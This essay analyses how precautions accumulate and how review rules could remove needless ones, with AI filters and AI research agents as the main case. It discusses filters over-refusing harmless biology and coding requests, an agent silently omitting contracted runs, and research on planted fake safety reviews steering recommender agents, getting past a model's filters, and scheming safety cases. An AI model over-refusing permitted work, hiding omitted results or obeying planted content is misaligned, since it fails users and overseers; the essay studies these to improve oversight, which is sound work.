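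Reviewing by stakes also makes it harder to hold a developer to the rule. An outsider can often see that a developer has removed a filter, but has to rely on someone's estimate of how much harm that could do. Developers and critics can each choose an estimate that favours the outcome they want. Reviewing by stakes also doesn't account for who wants the finding to be true, which was another reason for scrutinising reassuring results.

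### Arguments about side effects as a tactic

People who want to loosen a precaution can describe the change as protection against the precaution's side effects. A developer might present a weaker filter as "better support for defenders". One way to test such a claim is to count only the difference that the precaution makes. Wiener notes that workers who clean up toxic sites risk injury, but that they would also face some risk in another job, so only the difference between the two risks counts against the clean-up. Similarly, if a filter blocks 100 defenders and 80 of them can do the work almost as well with another tool, most of the harm to defenders comes from blocking the other 20. The same applies to the filter's benefits, since blocked attackers may also have other tools.

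People can also use side effects to stop new precautions. Esty writes that in the 1990s environmentalists came to see some proposals for risk analysis as an indirect way to deregulate. The *Contract with America*, a Republican legislative programme, called for an analysis covering 23 criteria for every rule that affected more than 100 people or cost more than $1 million. Esty agreed that this would severely hinder the regulator, but thought that lobbyists would find it harder to distort an open analysis with clear rules than a decision made without one. Wiener advises neither ignoring side effects nor insisting that a precaution have none, and limiting the analysis to minimise the combined cost of the analysis and the mistakes that remain.

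When both risks are serious, reviewers can apply the stricter standard to each reassuring claim instead of labelling the finding as a whole. In the cryptography dispute, people who favour a pause would have to show that it wouldn't leave defenders unprepared, and people who oppose it would have to show that thieves are unlikely to get the results, since either claim could give false reassurance. Checking both takes more work, and if neither side can support its claim, someone still has to decide what happens to the research in the meantime.

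## What happens to precautions that are hard to remove?

When nobody can settle whether a precaution is needed, it usually stays. Keeping any one precaution may be reasonable, since it is seldom much of a burden, but the precautions add up. This is a precautionary ratchet, in which people add precautions easily and rarely remove them. Extra scrutiny of findings that would relax precautions could make them even harder to remove.

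### A small model

Suppose an organisation adds ten needless precautions a year and removes a tenth of its stock of them each year. The stock grows until removals match additions, which happens at 100, because a tenth of 100 is ten. If the organisation removed half each year, the stock would settle at 20. In general, with a additions a year and a fraction r removed, the stock settles at

a / r

If each precaution takes a worker five minutes a week, 100 of them take more than a full eight-hour working day each week, while 20 take less than two hours. Precautions also build up slowly, so no single year stands out as the one when things went wrong. If a tenth are removed each year, an organisation that starts with none has about 65 after ten years.

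Stricter review of findings that would relax precautions lowers the removal rate, r. If it halved r from a tenth to a twentieth, the stock of needless precautions would settle at 200. The organisation could cancel this out by adding half as many needless precautions, so it matters how carefully it checks new ones. The model leaves out the main benefit of strict review, which is stopping people from removing precautions they need.

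### Why people leave them in place

An official who removes a safeguard gets little credit if nothing goes wrong and most of the blame if something does, but is rarely blamed for keeping a needless one. It can therefore be rational for the official to keep a safeguard that the public would be better off without.

The people a precaution burdens often have little reason to complain. If a security rule delays each of two million daily air passengers by 20 seconds, they lose about 11,000 hours a day in total, but no passenger loses enough time to campaign against the rule.

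A safeguard can also prevent the experience that would show it is unnecessary. While a town keeps a lake closed to swimmers, nobody finds out whether they would have fallen ill. Supporters of the closure can then cite the lack of illness as proof that it works.

### Safety clutter

Rae, Provan, Weber and Dekker introduced the term "safety clutter" in 2018 for work done in the name of safety that doesn't make operations safer. *Safety clutter*, a June 2026 study of construction by Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, lists the three ways the earlier paper said clutter grows: organisations duplicate checks; apply rules beyond the work they were meant for, such as making office staff follow procedures for high-risk field work; and specify simple tasks in too much detail. Accidents and outside pressure regularly prompt new safety work, but organisations seldom have occasion to look for work to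 drop. According to myosh, a safety software company, researchers found that none of the organisations they studied demanded evidence before adding a safety activity.

Researchers in the 2026 study held focus groups with 29 safety professionals and observed 11 building sites for about 200 hours. AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026) reports that one participant spent more than 90 minutes each morning on overlapping forms, and that one crew heard the same hazard information for the same task at three meetings in one day.

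This is good evidence that clutter exists, but the study didn't measure how much the organisations added or removed each year, or show that clutter causes serious injuries. Workers may be poor judges of a precaution against a rare accident, because a check that prevents one death in ten years looks useless on nearly every working day. Raheemy and colleagues warn that organisations can remove too much and weaken real protection. They treat clutter as a feature of how people carry out a precaution, so the remedy for three identical meetings may be to keep one of them.

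### Who may give blood

Some precautions are necessary at first but remain in place after the reasons for them no longer hold. In 1985 the FDA recommended that US blood banks turn away any man who had had sex with another man since 1977, even once. HIV was spreading through donated blood, and the first tests, introduced that year, missed recent infections. Later tests could miss an infection only for about the first ten days, but the ban remained. In 2010 a federal advisory committee called the ban suboptimal but voted 9–6 against changing it and asked for more research.

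The ban made some of that research difficult, since blood banks could learn little about the safety of donors they turned away. Important evidence came from Australia, which had moved to a one-year wait without a significant rise in HIV-positive donations. The FDA adopted the same wait in December 2015. In April 2020 it shortened the wait to three months, citing newer studies and data. The pandemic had just caused a severe blood shortage, which made the harm of turning donors away much more obvious.

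CBS News' *FDA eases blood donation policy regarding gay and bisexual men* reports that gay rights groups and medical societies opposed the three-month rule too. In May 2023 the FDA replaced it with individual assessment, under which every donor answers the same questions about recent sexual behaviour. PharmaNewsIntelligence's *FDA Finalizes Blood Donation Guidelines, Expands Eligibility* notes that Britain and Canada had already made this change. According to America's Blood Centers (2023), an association of community blood banks, the ENGAGE study found that injecting drugs, having more than two anal sex partners and having new ones were strong predictors of risk, and a British review, FAIR, had similar findings. ADVANCE, a US study supported by the FDA, found that the new questions could identify a group of men at low risk.

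The first relaxation took 30 years, and the next two took less than eight. A high standard of proof was reasonable throughout, because a mistake could give a patient HIV. But the FDA could have met that standard earlier if someone had paid for a study like ADVANCE when better tests arrived. Requiring proof before relaxing a precaution works badly when nobody is responsible for gathering the evidence.

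### Shoes at the airport

In December 2001 a passenger tried to set off explosives hidden in his shoes on a flight from Paris to Miami. The US began requiring passengers to remove their shoes at airport checkpoints in 2006 and ended the requirement in July 2025. Michigan Public's *Shoes off at the airport?* (2025) quotes Kristi Noem, then Homeland Security Secretary, crediting the change to new technology and several layers of screening. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, reports that one of those layers was a stricter identity-card law that took effect in May 2025.

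The explanation is plausible, but an outsider can't easily check it, because publishing how well scanners detect explosives in shoes would help attackers. This makes it hard to tell whether the rule was useful until 2025 or had been needless for years. We would expect fewer shoe bombs if the rule had deterred attackers, but also if few had wanted to try.

### How the rules on recombinant DNA came down

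Biologists working with recombinant DNA had a better way to find out whether their precautions were needed. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* describes their fear that this could make viruses more virulent or bacteria resistant to antibiotics. Much of the work used E. coli, a bacterium that lives in people, so an accident might have started an epidemic.

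On 23 June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) released strict guidelines that bound its own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors (NIH, 1976). The guidelines banned some experiments and assigned each of the others a level of containment, from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed facilities. NIH completed a major revision in December 1978 and then revised the guidelines about every three months. By the early 1980s, it had moved most common experiments to the lowest level or exempted them. The Congressional Research Service (1982), which advises the US Congress, reported that after ten years of experience, many people thought the early estimates of risk had been exaggerated.

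Because the guidelines allowed most research to continue under containment, people gained the experience they needed to judge the danger. Safe work in a sealed laboratory is only weak evidence about what would happen outside it, so NIH also paid for experiments on the risks. In one experiment, scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into E. coli and found that the bacteria were far less able to infect mice than the virus was. The levels of containment also helped, because NIH could move a type of experiment down one level and watch for problems before lowering it further.

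It also helped that the restrictions mainly affected a small, well-organised group. Biologists knew exactly which experiments the guidelines were delaying, and they sat on the committee that advised NIH. Their interest in ending the delays could have led them to judge the evidence too favourably, but decades of later research supported their judgement. Even with these advantages, NIH was slow to start. The 1976 guidelines had no clear procedure for timely revision, and for two years a proposal to change them could look like an attempt to break them. The episode probably delayed research by no more than two or three years.

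### Nuclear power and the cost of tightening

Critics of nuclear regulation often describe it as a ratchet. The physicist Bernard Cohen, in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990), blamed "regulatory ratcheting" for quadrupling the cost of a US plant between the early 1970s and the early 1980s, on top of inflation. Regulators kept adding requirements, sometimes during construction, which forced builders to tear out finished work while paying interest on their loans.

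Regulation was not the only cause, though. In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Eash-Gates, Trancik and colleagues (2020) studied five decades of US cost data and found that "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, made up over half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. Some soft costs may come from regulation, for example if an inspection rule requires more supervisors, so the two accounts overlap. Neither account shows how many requirements were needless, since an expensive safeguard can still be worth having.

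The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has a rule that limits this kind of tightening. Section 50.109 of its regulations defines a "backfit" as a change to a plant or its procedures that a new or reinterpreted requirement imposes after a set stage, such as the issue of an operating licence. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Backfitting*, the NRC must show in a documented analysis that the change would bring a "substantial increase" in overall protection that justifies the costs. It considers the cost of shutting the plant down during the work, and whether extra complexity could make the plant less safe.

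Suppose the NRC wants every plant to install another backup pump. If the plants are already adequately safe, the NRC has the burden of proof. But if they need the pump to be adequately safe, the NRC must require it regardless of cost. The NRC doesn't have to justify the cost of making a plant comply with existing rules, and in an emergency it can act first and document its reasons later. In 1987 a federal appeals court struck down an earlier version of the rule because it didn't clearly stop the NRC from weighing cost when deciding what adequate protection required.

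Under the plant-change rules described earlier, an operator who wants to reduce safety generally needs permission, and a regulator who wants to require more than adequate safety needs a justification. A strict standard for relaxing precautions can therefore exist alongside a real standard for adding them. In the model, the backfit rule lowers a, the yearly additions. If it halved a, the stock would settle at 50 instead of 100. But the rule doesn't remove requirements already in force, and it can block a useful safeguard when the accident is so rare that nobody can estimate the benefit well.

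The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) assumes that cancer risk is proportional to radiation dose, however small the dose, and requires operators to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable". Together these can act as a ratchet, because every dose counts as somewhat harmful and operators must reduce it further whenever a reduction becomes reasonable. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider its radiation limits and to consider fixed limits instead.

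Direct evidence about very small doses is almost impossible to get. Under the proportional model, a dose of one millisievert, about a third of what an average person receives from natural sources in a year, would cause cancer in roughly one person in 10,000. About 40% of people develop cancer anyway, so a study comparing exposed and unexposed people would need hundreds of millions in each group to detect the difference, and scientists have to extrapolate from larger doses instead. A 2023 study by Richardson and colleagues of about 310,000 nuclear workers found that cancer deaths rose with dose, even among workers with fairly low total doses, which supports the proportional model at those doses.

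The order called the model scientifically unsound before the NRC had reconsidered it, so officials knew which answer the president wanted. A limit may well be stricter than necessary, but a review that starts from that conclusion is poor evidence for it.

### What AI filters cost

The filters on AI models have come to need much less computing power. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested an early version of Anthropic's filters on 5,000 ordinary conversations. The filters made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of them and increased the computing power needed by 23.7%. A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a version that flagged 0.05% of real traffic. It used a fortieth as much computing power as an intermediate design, which used about 50% more than the original type. If those ratios apply to the 2025 figure,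 the extra computing power needed fell from about 24% to about 1%.

Claude Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026 with much broader filters, which sent flagged requests to a less capable model. The filters affected under 5% of sessions. The Hacker News (2026) treats this figure as an upper limit on the disruption, not a false-positive rate, because it includes correct blocks. The burden on one group can also be much heavier than the average. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch.

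Filters can interfere with work unrelated to their purpose. On a programming benchmark, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser filters, scored 60.9%. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the gap reflects tasks interrupted by its earlier, less precise cybersecurity filters, and notes that none of the listed topics concerned cybersecurity. The size of the effect is uncertain because each score has a standard error of about two points, and chance alone could produce a gap this large about 7% of the time.

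The same blog describes a more surprising drawback. In one series of simulated attacks on Fable 5.1, the filters passed 64% of requests to another model. Every successful attack came from those requests, with none among the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the filters were probably passing on the most dangerous requests, but they were also sending those requests to models with weaker defences.

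### Three months of changes

Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Anthropic's Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. After the US government learned of this, it imposed export controls on 12 June that led Anthropic to suspend the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that much weaker models could do the same things, so the method gave attackers no special advantage. The company still tightened its cybersecurity filter, training a new one that blocks the method more than 99% of the time, and accepted that it would flag more harmless coding requests. Precautions usually ratchet up this way, with an incident prompting a new one even though the developer thinks the incident showed little danger.

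Anthropic then loosened both sets of filters. On 7 August, 59 days after launch, it introduced a narrower biology filter after consulting experts inside and outside the company. This cut the number of biology requests sent to the other model by about 85%. The looser cybersecurity filters on Fable 5.1 followed in September. They still stopped the model from writing code that exploits software flaws, but Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that they blocked 60% fewer harmless requests.

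The usual reasons that precautions become hard to remove were weak here. The interventions burdened paying customers, who could leave. Joseph Perla, who runs a company that directs requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions (Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026)). A developer can also get some evidence that a filter is too strict by finding harmless requests among those it blocked, whereas a town that closes a beach can't learn much from seeing it empty.

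But that evidence covers only one kind of mistake. Anthropic gave a figure for the 85% reduction but none for how often the new biology filter catches dangerous research, writing only that it would "still generally trigger." A developer that relies on complaints will learn much more about reasons to loosen its filters than about reasons to tighten them, because customers complain about blocked requests and nobody complains about dangerous ones that get through.

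Safeguards that users don't notice could accumulate more easily. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which Claude assesses each conversation for misuse after it responds. It catches 78% of the conversations that a stronger filter flags, with a false-positive rate of 1%, and it takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. In a million harmless conversations, it would wrongly flag about 10,000. Few of those users would know, because the assessment doesn't block their requests, so the loss of privacy and the demands on reviewers' time would be easy to overlook.

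In June, Anthropic apologised for using safeguards on Fable 5 that users couldn't see, and made them visible within days (Willison, 2026). It had hidden them because it could target hidden safeguards more narrowly and so block fewer harmless requests. Visible safeguards are easier for attackers to probe, but they also let users notice when one is unnecessary.

### Are AI safeguards piling up?

One reply to the worry about ratchets is that AI developers now weaken safeguards more often than they add them. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, for example, and competition gives every developer a reason to loosen safeguards that slow it down. If so, r is already high, and the greater danger is that developers remove precautions they need.

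Nobody appears to have published a count that would settle this question. Developers have weakened some promises about future models but have also added filters, monitoring and access checks to current ones. A simple count would be misleading, because one dropped promise to pause could matter more than ten new filters.

The reply is most convincing for precautions that slow a developer's own work or annoy its customers. The developer has a strong reason to remove these, so close review is unlikely to leave many needless ones in place. The reply is weaker for precautions that burden people with little influence over the developer, such as independent researchers and volunteers who maintain free software. Fable 5's launch filters blocked both biology students and professional biologists. The August change mostly helped people with everyday and educational questions, while professional researchers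 had to wait for an access programme. When Anthropic began enrolling people in that programme in September, only organisations in the US could join.

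## How could a review rule be strict about relaxation and still correct needless precautions?

A developer can demand strong evidence before relaxing a precaution and still remove needless ones, as long as someone is assigned to gather that evidence and has time to do it. Several parts of such a procedure have worked in other fields, but nobody appears to have tested them together on AI safety findings.

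### Settling the terms before the results

Someone outside the team that wants the change should label a finding by whether it would relax or tighten a precaution, and record how much harm would follow if the finding were wrong. Nuclear plant operators make the initial judgement about their own changes, which is how San Onofre's steam generators avoided a full review. Independent labelling of AI findings is only a proposal. If people dispute a label because the precaution creates its own risks, the labeller can send the finding for close review regardless of the label.

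The developer should also write down the standard of proof before anyone has results. Psychology journals have tried this with Registered Reports, which they accept or reject based on the study's plan, before the results exist. *An Excess of Positive Results* compared 71 of these with 152 ordinary papers and found that the results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Researchers may save this format for riskier ideas, but less selective reporting probably explains part of the gap.

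Writing a plan down in advance may not be enough. *Preregistration in practice* found that preregistered studies had no fewer positive results than similar studies without a registered plan. The difference from Registered Reports may be that those require an outsider to approve the plan and to accept the outcome either way. This is only a guess, because neither comparison was a randomised experiment, but it suggests that someone other than the developer should approve the standard.

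### What a finished report leaves out

A standard set in advance helps little if nobody can tell whether the agent followed it. In *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, Waks and Glocker (2026) propose "study contracts" for AI research agents. Before the work starts, a person approves a fixed description of the question, data, comparisons, scoring, list of runs and evidence each claim will need. The agent can propose changes but can't approve them. Software then compares the contract with records of what the agent did.

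Suppose the contract lists 24 runs and the agent reports 20. A reviewer who reads only the report may find the results consistent. With the contract, the reviewer can see that four runs are missing and ask whether the model did something dangerous in them.

Even the most intelligent reader needs a study's contract to judge whether the study is acceptable. Two studies could have identical reports, neither of which includes a certain file. If only one study's contract required the file, that study is unacceptable and the other is acceptable, but a reader who has only the reports can't tell which is which.

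Waks and Glocker tried this on eight pairs of study packages, each with a sound version and a faulty one. They showed 18 AI models the packages without the contracts. Six of the faults left a visible contradiction, such as a broad claim beside narrow evidence, and 16 to 18 of the models flagged each of these. The other two faults were omissions. Two models flagged the missing description of how the data had been split, and one flagged the missing results file. A simple program that had the contracts caught all eight faults and raised no false alarms.

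The comparison heavily favours the program, because it had a rule written for each fault, while the models had instructions to abstain if they lacked information. No model called a faulty package clean. Waks and Glocker wrote all the faults themselves and haven't yet given the program and the models the same information. The experiment supports the modest point that reviewers need to know what should be in a report. A contract can't show that the approved study was good, and it fails if the agent can alter the records.

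Waks and Glocker would fix in advance the rules for how an agent adapts, such as when it may retry or stop, and treat anything outside those rules as exploratory. Fixing everything in advance could stop the agent from responding to what it finds. Parts of their system exist as a prototype. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) describes a similar contract for brain-imaging research. That contract also limits the number of review cycles and specifies when the agent must call in a person.

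### A reviewer with nothing to gain

Before anyone acts on a finding that would relax a precaution, a reviewer who does not depend on the model that produced the finding should rerun the analysis from the raw data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same provider, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake.

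Switching to a different model helps less than one would hope. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two kinds of AI judge, and paying for each vendor's higher tier didn't remove them. Kohli's panel of nine models did no better than its best member, and on one test it scored 78% to that member's 84%. A developer would probably do better with one strong model from another company, plus a person reviewing the high-stakes findings, than with a large panel.

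There is good experimental evidence that the reviewer's interests matter too. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. Half of them got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a flat fee from a central pool. An independent agency rechecked a random 20% of the readings without warning, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

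Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely put a plant within the legal limit, often just barely. The new system cut such false reports by 80%, and the plants then polluted less. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better people. The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. According to 3ie, which supported the study, Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment and double-checking in January 2015.

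AI developers could pay into a similar pool, which would assign reviewers to findings. The developers would also have to give those reviewers access to their models and logs, which outside testers now get only on the developers' terms.

### Paying someone to object

A reviewer who sets out to confirm a result may not look very hard for reasons to doubt it. Assurance 2.0, a method for writing safety cases, requires a search for such reasons, which it calls "defeaters" (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020). Suppose a developer claims that a looser filter still stops attacks. One defeater would be that the test used only last year's attacks, which weakens the evidence without showing that the claim is false. Another would be an attack that gets through, which contradicts the claim.

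The developer has to answer each defeater (a reason to doubt the safety case) by refuting it, fixing the problem or openly accepting the remaining doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that the case has failed if a significant doubt remains. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest asking a different team to write a "countercase", an argument that the system is unsafe.

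Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, tried the method on a real AI safety case. Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, partly because it would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans. As a counterexample, the reviewers cited the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which a faulty software update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any stealth. They also asked how long the case would stay valid, since developers are building some of the abilities it assumes the model lacks. This was a single case whose full set of flaws is unknown, so it can't show what share of flaws such a team would find.

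Another option is to pay people to look for mistakes, as the University of Bern's *ERROR* project does for published psychology research. Reviewers get a base fee and more for severe errors, and the authors are paid too if their work holds up. A reviewer paid this way has a reason to exaggerate, so someone else should decide whether an objection succeeds. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) say in *Defeater Cards* that current practice is largely ad hoc and open to gaming. They propose attaching a rationale, scope and severity to each objection, which also makes frivolous ones easier to dismiss. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves warn that "excessive conservatism" can lead people to reject good systems.

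Even a thorough exchange of this kind is wasted if the decision-maker doesn't understand it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues worry that AI can produce coherent safety documents that nobody really understands. They propose testing whether decision-makers can explain the argument, predict what follows from it and say what would change it. They have devised such tests but haven't yet given them to anyone.

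### Small trials and review dates

If a finding that supports relaxing a precaution survives the extra scrutiny, the developer should write down what would make it stop the rollout, then loosen the precaution for a small share of users at first and keep monitoring. NIH did something similar when it lowered containment requirements for recombinant DNA research one level at a time.

A small trial is good at finding common problems but can miss rare ones. Suppose a looser filter allows one dangerous answer per 100,000 requests and monitoring catches half of them. The trial would need about 600,000 requests to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. A rarer catastrophe would probably not show up. A small trial is also impossible for an irreversible step such as publishing a model's weights.

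Every precaution should also have a review date and a named person who must gather evidence by then. Some laws have expiry dates, but for AI safeguards this is mainly a proposal. A minor precaution could lapse on its review date unless someone justifies keeping it. A precaution against a catastrophe should stay unless the evidence supports removing it, but the review ensures that someone examines that evidence.

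In the earlier model of the precautionary ratchet, strict review halved the removal rate to a twentieth a year, which doubled the stock of needless precautions to 200. Review dates could more than offset this. If the organisation also reviewed every precaution once every five years and recognised half of the needless ones, it would remove roughly another tenth of them each year. The stock would settle at about 67, fewer than the 100 it had without strict review.

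Relaxations need dates as well. A filter that was strict enough in March may not be strict enough for the model released in September.

### Why alarms need checks too

If nobody checks findings that call for more precautions, inventing a danger becomes an easy way to influence a decision. In *Voluntary Servitude* (2026), Zendel, Levy and colleagues tested AI agents that recommend services after reading public reviews. When an attacker planted reviews with invented safety warnings about legitimate providers, the agents chose the attacker's preferred provider 60% of the time. They did so 8% of the time when the planted reviews alleged unethical conduct instead, and less than 1% of the time when no reviews were planted.

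The researchers then told three of the models to find independent support before rejecting a provider on safety grounds. The attack's success rate fell from 68.4% to 3.6%, although the agents still mentioned the warnings in nearly every answer. The researchers didn't test an attacker who also fakes the supporting evidence. The rule also delays action on genuine warnings that come from a single source.

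A developer can reduce that delay by acting on a serious alarm at once with a temporary precaution and requiring corroboration before making it permanent. It should also check a sample of the findings that don't get close review, chosen at random because an AI system can choose very poorly. *CT0* (2026) tested an AI system that could pass on about a quarter of 47,000 groups of security alerts for review. Its selection contained only 6% of the groups linked to real incidents, compared with about 25% expected from a random quarter and 42% found by counting alerts. The system saw little more than alert types and rough counts, so one with more information might do better, but the developer would need a random sample to find out.

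### A hundred hours a week

Suppose a developer gets 200 AI-generated findings a week, 40 of which would relax a precaution, and has 100 hours to review them. Spending two hours on each of those 40 takes 80 hours. The other 20 hours are enough to spend an hour each on 20 of the remaining 160 findings, a randomly chosen eighth. If a faulty test causes one false alarm a week, the sample has an 82% chance of including at least one within 13 weeks. It will also catch some relaxing findings that were mislabelled as routine.

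Two hours is an average, so the reviewers could spend one hour on each of 36 findings and eleven on each of the four that matter most. The review of Google DeepMind's safety case took six people about a day a week for three months, or over 600 hours, so a developer could do a review that long for only a few decisions a year.

Suppose a tenth of all findings are wrong and reviewers catch 20% of errors in half an hour, 40% in an hour and 60% in two hours. Each week there would then be four cases of false reassurance, of which an average of 1.6 would get past review.

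Suppose relaxing findings double to 80 a week while the other findings stay at 160. This could easily happen, because agents can produce more findings at little cost while the number of reviewers stays the same. If the developer keeps the random sample and cuts the time per relaxing finding to one hour, 4.8 cases of false reassurance get through each week, three times as many as before. Dropping the sample and spending its 20 hours on relaxing findings would add only 15 minutes to each, and nobody would check the alarms.

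If the developer keeps the two-hour standard, 40 findings that would relax precautions join the queue each week, and after 13 weeks it holds 520. Needless precautions stay in place in the meantime, but that is usually less harmful than removing necessary ones. The developer can start with the precautions that burden people most, limit how many findings each team may submit, and hire more reviewers if the queue keeps growing.

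### The alternatives, and how people would game them

| Rule | What 100 hours buys | An easy way to game it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra review for relaxing findings | Two hours on each of 40, one hour on an eighth of the rest | Label a relaxing finding as routine |
| Equal review for all | Half an hour on each of 200 | Submit many trivial findings to shorten every review |
| Review by stakes alone | More time wherever the estimated harm is greatest | Underestimate the harm |
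| No relaxation on AI evidence without human replication | About four replications, at three days each | Have a person rerun the agent's code and call it a replication |

Equal review needs no labels, and at the catch rates above it finds 4 errors a week, compared with 3.2 under the extra-review rule. But only 0.8 of those 4 are cases of false reassurance, while the extra-review rule finds 2.4 such cases. The extra-review rule is therefore better if a case of false reassurance causes more than 1.5 times as much harm as another error. That is almost certainly true for a safeguard against biological weapons, but it might not be for a filter on coding advice.

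Review by stakes alone best fits the reasoning about consequences, but it depends on estimates that people with an interest in the outcome can skew. Mandatory human replication gives the strongest protection against errors that AI systems share. But with 40 findings a week that would relax precautions and time to replicate only four, it would leave most needless precautions in place, so it makes more sense for irreversible decisions.

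A developer could avoid the extra review by splitting one large relaxation into many small ones. Measuring every change against the last fully reviewed version would prevent this. For example, if a change can skip close review only when it lets through less than 1% more dangerous requests, the second of two 0.9% changes would need close review because the total increase would be about 1.8%.

Other ways of gaming the review need different remedies. Waks and Glocker point out that an agent rewarded for meeting its contract could propose narrow, trivial studies, so a person should set the question. Reviewers should be suspicious of results that cluster just inside a pass mark, since Gujarat's auditors produced the same pattern. A developer that picks its own paid opponent may pick a weak one, which is a reason to assign opponents at random.

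People who want to keep precautions can also game the rule, for example by renewing every one on its review date without looking at the evidence. The random sample should therefore include renewals, and the developer could publish how many precautions it reviewed each year and how many it removed.
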